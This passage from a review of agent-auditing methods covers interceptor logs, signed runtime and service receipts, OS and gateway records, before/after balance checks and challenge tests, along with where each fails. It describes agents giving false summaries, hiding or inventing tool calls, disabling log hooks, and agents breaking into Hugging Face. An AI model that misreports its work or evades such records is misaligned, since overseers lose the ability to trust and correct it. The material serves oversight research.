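At the 40-step limit and on two other coding benchmarks, GateAudit cut the number of attempts that had to run in full by 54% to 87%. With 40 agents and 500 tasks, it completed about 3,315 of the 20,000 attempts. It saved less time, because the short runs take time too. In a live test on Nvidia H100 chips, GateAudit took 19.8% less time than running everything. That saving came from not repeating finished attempts, since the live tests were too small for the betting to eliminate any rival. The short runs also cost money. With 40 agents, Panda estimates that GateAudit would cost $4,905 to $6,274,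 compared with $7,611 for running everything and $4,060 for a simpler sampling method that skips the short runs.

GateAudit accepts the finished attempts without running them again, so it could miss errors among them. Panda tested this by altering 2% of the 1,043 accepted results in a contest between four agents. Without any check, the audit named the wrong winner in 31.5% of 200 trials. With a spot check of 150 randomly chosen results, it never named the wrong winner and detected the alterations in 94.0% of trials, close to the detection formula's value of about 95% (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). When the check found an error, the audit stopped relying on the short runs, which raised the average number of complete runs from 924 to 1,903. Panda notes that passing the spot check does not by itself guarantee the 5% limit, because a few errors could remain and the margin may be very small.

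The guarantee also covers only one set of runs. When Panda ran the same four agents on the same 18 tasks with a different Nvidia chip, small rounding differences changed five of one agent's runs, and that agent won instead.

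## Records of an agent's actions that the agent does not write

An auditor needs a record made by someone or something other than the agent to check whether the agent's log is right. This record could come from a program on the same computer, the files the agent changed, or the company that received the request. Its value depends on which faults it can reveal. The plumber's payment showed four kinds: a false summary, a false log, a summary and a log that are both false, and an action missing from both.

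Records made further from the agent generally reveal more of these faults, but they are harder to get.

### Logs that the agent cannot change

The harness is the nearest place to keep such a record. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, a tool for running controlled experiments on agents. TRACE runs each trial in a new temporary folder. A logging extension in the harness records the text sent to the model, every tool call and every file change in the folder, and TRACE does not expose this extension to the agent. An agent is less likely to tamper with a log it doesn't know about, but hiding a log protects it less than locking it does, especially as the harness gives agents a command line by default.

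Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, lock the log. Their agents at Oracle investigate database failures and write a structured account of each step, including the tool they called, its input and output, and their reasons. Three interceptors record the same work separately:

- A wrapper around each local tool program copies every request and response.
- A hook in the command shell records each command before it runs.
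- A watcher records which files appear, change or disappear.

The agent can read these logs but has no permission to write to them. After the session, a script compares the agent's account with the logs. If the account describes a call that no interceptor recorded, the agent may have made it up. If an interceptor recorded a call that the account omits, the agent may have hidden it. For calls that appear in both, the script compares the tool's name and the inputs. It then gives the session a fidelity score between 0 and 1.

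Vispute and Kadam give an example of an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its request contained `region=Ashburn`. Someone who read only the agent's account would have had no reason to doubt it, because the search happened and presumably returned real data. The script finds the error because the wrapper copied the actual request, regardless of what the agent later wrote about it.

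Interceptors can therefore reveal a false summary. They can also reveal a false or missing entry in the harness's log, but only for calls that pass through them. If the step that turned 4000 into 400000 ran before the wrapper, the wrapper would record 400000 and expose the change. If that step ran inside the tool program, the wrapper would record 4000, just as the log did. The wrapper would also miss the second payment if the tool's networking code resent the request. A false "paid" from the service would pass through the wrapper unchanged.

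This design requires trusting the operator, who installs the interceptors and keeps their logs. The agent may also be able to disable the shell hook, although Vispute and Kadam state that it cannot. A script can normally clear this kind of hook with one command, but the hook would record that command first. All three interceptors write to the same directory, so a full disk could stop all three from recording. Vispute and Kadam have not yet published fidelity scores from real use.

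### Receipts signed by the runtime

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) adds signatures. The runtime (another name for the harness) runs each tool and creates a receipt containing the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, a few extracted facts such as a sender's name, and the time. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives.

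The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's number, and tags each claim in its answer with the receipt that supports it. A checking program then compares each claim with its receipt. If an email search returned three messages from Alice and the answer mentions five, the program can detect the error from the count on the receipt.

Basu tested this on 1,800 synthetic answers, of which 600 were clean and 1,200 contained a planted falsehood (200 of each kind). The system wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers.

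| Planted falsehood | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six rates average about 87%. The two figures should match because each kind of error appeared equally often. Even 87% is well above the 68% of the next best method in the comparison. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

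All of these tests involve false summaries. A receipt can't expose a false entry by the harness, because the harness also writes the receipt. It also wouldn't reveal a payment that the networking code sent twice. In answers the system rated "fully verified", 1.3% of the claims were still wrong, mostly because a tool had returned bad data and the receipt had recorded it accurately.

If only the signer has the key, a valid signature shows who signed a record and that the record hasn't changed since, but not that the record was true. A signed receipt for the payment service's false "paid" would pass every signature check. Similarly, a ballot-marking device could sign a QR code for Ames when the voter chose Brown.

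Basu signs receipts with HMAC, in which the same secret key both creates and checks a signature. An auditor given the key to check receipts could therefore also forge them, and so could the operator at any time. Basu's formula also leaves the result count and the extracted facts out of the signature, although Basu states that changing the count would invalidate it. The signature does cover a hash of the stored output, so an auditor should recompute the count and the facts from that output.

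### Operating-system and network records

The operating system starts every program and opens every file and network connection, whether or not the harness logs them. Suppose an agent runs a Python script that deletes 40 files. The harness may log one command, while a monitor in the operating system can record all 40 deletions. AgentSight, one of the systems in Wang and colleagues' survey, works at this level.

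Records that the agent does not write are better at revealing actions missing from its log than at revealing a wrong amount. A monitor may record that process 4127 contacted the payment service at 09:14, but if it can't read the encrypted request, the record won't show whether the payment was $40 or $4,000. The monitor also can't record anything that a tool does on another company's servers. Its records still depend on the operating system and the people who administer the computer being trustworthy.

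A gateway that all traffic must pass through can produce more readable records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* works through an invented case of a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The paper first narrows this to a claim an auditor can check, that a person approved the recipient and any attachment of every such email in March 2026. The auditor then compares the agent's log with those of an authorization server, which records each permission a person grants, and a mail gateway, which records each email that leaves the firm and a hash of any attachment.

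For one email, all three logs agree. A user approved it at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered it four seconds later to the approved recipient, with the approved attachment. For another, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window. The gateway delivered that email to a press address, but the authorization server recorded no permission for it. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim.

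For a third email, the agent's log contains no permission, and a storage migration has destroyed an hour of the authorization server's log. The paper calls this email undecidable, which seems right, since a lost record is not evidence for or against an approval. Proving the claim takes much more evidence than disproving it, because the auditor needs a complete list of the emails that left. The agent's log can't provide that list, but the gateway's log can if every email must pass through the gateway.

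All three logs can expose a misbehaving agent or a fault in one system, but they belong to the firm, which could alter them before handing them over. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore recommends that another party hold a checkpoint, a fingerprint of the log at a given time, so that any later alteration would show.

Outside investigators may also have to rely on records from the company they are investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew mainly on two sets of records about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face: a copy of a message board where the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI supplied both to the investigators, who could ask for more.

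### Comparing files and balances before and after

An auditor can also look at what changed instead of at the actions themselves. They copy the relevant files or database before the agent starts and again when it finishes, then check whether the logged actions account for every difference.

Suppose the account that pays the plumber holds $10,000, and nothing else goes in or out. After one payment of $40, it should hold $9,960. A balance of $9,920 would show the second payment, and $6,000 would show that the amount had changed from $40 to $4,000. If the balance is still $10,000 after the bank has had time to process the payment, the service's report of "paid" was wrong.

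Checking the log against the bank balance is probably the closest that agents come to an independent count, because the balance reflects every payment, logged or not. Election officials use similar arithmetic when they check how many blank ballot sheets are left. The auditor still has to trust the bank, and should get the balance from it directly. If the figure came through the agent's payment tool, a faulty conversion step could distort it as well.

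The method reveals only lasting changes. If an agent copies a customer file, emails the copy and deletes it, the folder looks the same as before. Reading a medical record may leave no trace in the data. Opposite changes can also cancel out, as when an extra $40 payment and an unrelated $40 refund fall on the same day.

A shared database adds another difficulty, because staff and other agents may change it at the same time. If two bookings are cancelled and the agent's log lists only one, a staff member or another agent may have cancelled the other. Researchers can avoid this by giving each agent its own fresh folder, as Hagar does, but a hotel can't give each agent its own copy of the reservation system.

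### Receipts signed by the receiving service

Figuera wants the service that receives a request to sign for it. In the proposed system, called Sello, a hotel cancellation would work like this:

1. The agent sends the request with an authorization token, a signed digital pass that includes the owner's public encryption key. The owner is the person or company that the agent acts for.
2. The hotel's service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
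3. It writes a receipt containing hashes of the request and the response, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the service's own key, and posts it to a public log that allows additions but no changes.
5. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

The agent and its operator don't have the service's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt. They also can't redirect one by swapping in another encryption key, because that would invalidate the token. This makes the receipts more independent of the operator than records from any software the operator runs.

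In the plumber example, a payment service that received a request for 400000 would sign a hash of that request. The owner would hash the request in the agent's log, which gives the amount as 4000, and find that the two hashes differ. The service's hash alone wouldn't reveal the real amount, so the owner would have to try likely amounts or ask the service.

A second payment would produce a second receipt. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they come from the same service and have the same token, type of action, hashes and time to the nearest second. A request resent after a timeout would normally arrive more than a second later, so its receipt would count separately, but two identical payments within one second could be counted as one.

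The false "paid" remains a problem, because the service would sign its own mistake. A service could also collude with the operator and issue false receipts. If an action involves several services, the owner can check whether the others issued receipts too, but the plumber's payment may involve only one.

### Missing receipts and reluctant services

Sello cannot prove that the owner has every receipt. If the agent uses a service that doesn't take part, or deletes a file on the operator's own computer, there is no receipt. An empty log could mean that the agent did nothing or that it acted where no receipts are issued.

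Receipts can also go missing after a service issues them. Figuera gives the example of a log operator who returns only ten of twenty receipts. Those ten would still pass every check. An owner could download the whole log and search it, or services could post each receipt to several logs so that one dishonest operator couldn't hide it. A log could also sign a statement that its search results are complete, but the current version of Sello doesn't support this.

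Figuera also suggests that certain services send a receipt every few seconds, even when the agent makes no calls. A gap would then suggest that someone was blocking receipts, but it wouldn't show what the agent did in the meantime. Nobody has built this yet.

The larger obstacle is that, by Figuera's own account, no services have adopted Sello and none currently has a reason to. A law could require receipts, payment platforms could refuse to settle payments without them, or customers could pay more for services that provide them. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses. But as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out, the Act's logging article does not specify which records would show whether a particular claim is true.

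Figuera compared seven similar projects and concluded that the receiving service does not sign the receipts in any of them. This seems a little unfair to Signet, where the tool server signs its responses with its own key. But a tool server may run on the operator's computer, and then its signature isn't independent evidence.

Auditors can use bank statements and hotels' booking lists now, without waiting for any of these systems. The receiver of the agent's action already keeps these records, and they need no special cryptography. Checking a few of them by hand is slow, and their formats vary, but it seems well worth the trouble for a company's largest payments.

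### Cost and privacy

Signing takes little computing time. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds to create a Sello receipt, which takes up 467 bytes. A hundred thousand receipts would occupy about 47 megabytes, and the owner could check them all in about 32 seconds. These figures come from a laptop with a simulated log, so they leave out the time needed to send receipts over a network.

Privacy is harder to protect because, although Sello encrypts the contents of receipts, anyone can see which service signed each one and which receipts share a token. A stranger might learn that one agent had contacted a cancer clinic's booking service four times in a week, though not whose agent it was. Anyone who has the token, including the operator, can look up all the receipts linked to it. An owner who loses the decryption key can never read the old receipts again.

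Interceptor logs are more revealing because they contain the requests and responses themselves. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a full record of an agent's work may expose sensitive data, but a short summary may omit what someone needs to dispute a decision. They recommend giving people different views of the same record, linked by a common identifier. A traveller might see only the cancellation and who authorised it, while an auditor could also see the permissions and the policy in force.

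The table assumes that each system works as designed.

| Record | Who makes it | False summary | False log | Both false | Missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor log | The operator's software | Yes | Yes | If the change comes before the interceptor | If the call passes through it |
| Runtime receipt | The harness | Yes | No | No | No |
| Operating-system or network record | The computer or a gateway | Sometimes | Sometimes | If it can read the request | If the action uses that computer or route |
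| Comparison before and after | Whoever stores the data | If the action left a lasting change | If the action left a lasting change | If the action left a lasting change | If the action left a lasting change |
| Service receipt | The service that received the request | Yes | Yes | Unless the service is wrong | If the service takes part |

### Doing the work again

An auditor can check some claims without any record of the agent's actions. If an agent reports that all the tests pass, the auditor can run them on the same version of the code. Basu's system does this kind of check for agents whose tool calls the runtime can't sign. It reopens the web pages they cite and repeats their calculations, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. A hand count of ballots also repeats an earlier count, and it works because counting paper ballots doesn't change them.

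Many of the most important actions can't be repeated safely. Paying the plumber again would cost another $40, and nobody can delete the same file twice. Some actions can't be undone either. Shi and DiFranzo note that restoring a code repository does not take back a message someone has already received. Only two of the 63 documents they examined clearly described how to recover from a wrong action.

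Even when repeating a check is harmless, the result may differ because conditions have changed. In Vispute and Kadam's main example, an agent traced a database failure to a server that had run out of memory. Someone who repeated the checks after engineers had fixed the server would find nothing wrong, but the agent could still have been right.

Vispute and Kadam call this live replay. They also propose mock replay, in which a model works through the case again using the tool results saved from the original run. This is a safe way to find out whether a newer model would reach the same diagnosis. It can't test the saved results because it reuses them, so a false "paid" in the log will appear in every mock replay.

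Models also vary from run to run, so a different result the second time doesn't prove that the first report was false. To limit this variation, Hagar repeats each experiment and can fix in advance what a search tool returns. Other researchers often don't publish enough for anyone to try repeating their work. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Research Agents* that 83% of 24 automated research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

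### Testing a record before the action takes effect

Another approach from verifiable voting is the Benaloh challenge, which voters use to test the encryption in STAR-Vote, a research design. Appel and colleagues explain that the machine must print the ballot and commit to its encrypted version before the voter indicates whether they will cast the ballot or challenge it. A challenge reveals the vote, so the voter must discard that ballot and start again.

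The order matters because software can behave well when it detects a test. Appel and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software behaved properly in tests but not in normal use. Voters can't challenge the ballots they cast, but a machine that encrypts 10% of votes wrongly at random has only about a 4% chance of passing 30 challenges.

A similar test could be used on an agent's harness. Before each payment, the harness would send an outside gateway a hash of its log entry, then the payment request. The gateway would randomly either forward the payment or cancel it and demand the log entry. If the entry showed 4000 and the request was for 400000, the gateway would have proof that the log was wrong. If the gateway cancelled one request in ten, the agent would need about 11 extra attempts for every 100 payments that went through.

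This would test only whether the log matches the request. A cancelled payment never reaches the payment service, so the challenge couldn't reveal a false "paid" or a payment that the service processed twice. If the model had requested the wrong amount, the log would still match the request and the harness would pass. STAR-Vote has the same gap, since its challenge can't reveal a wrong printed name.
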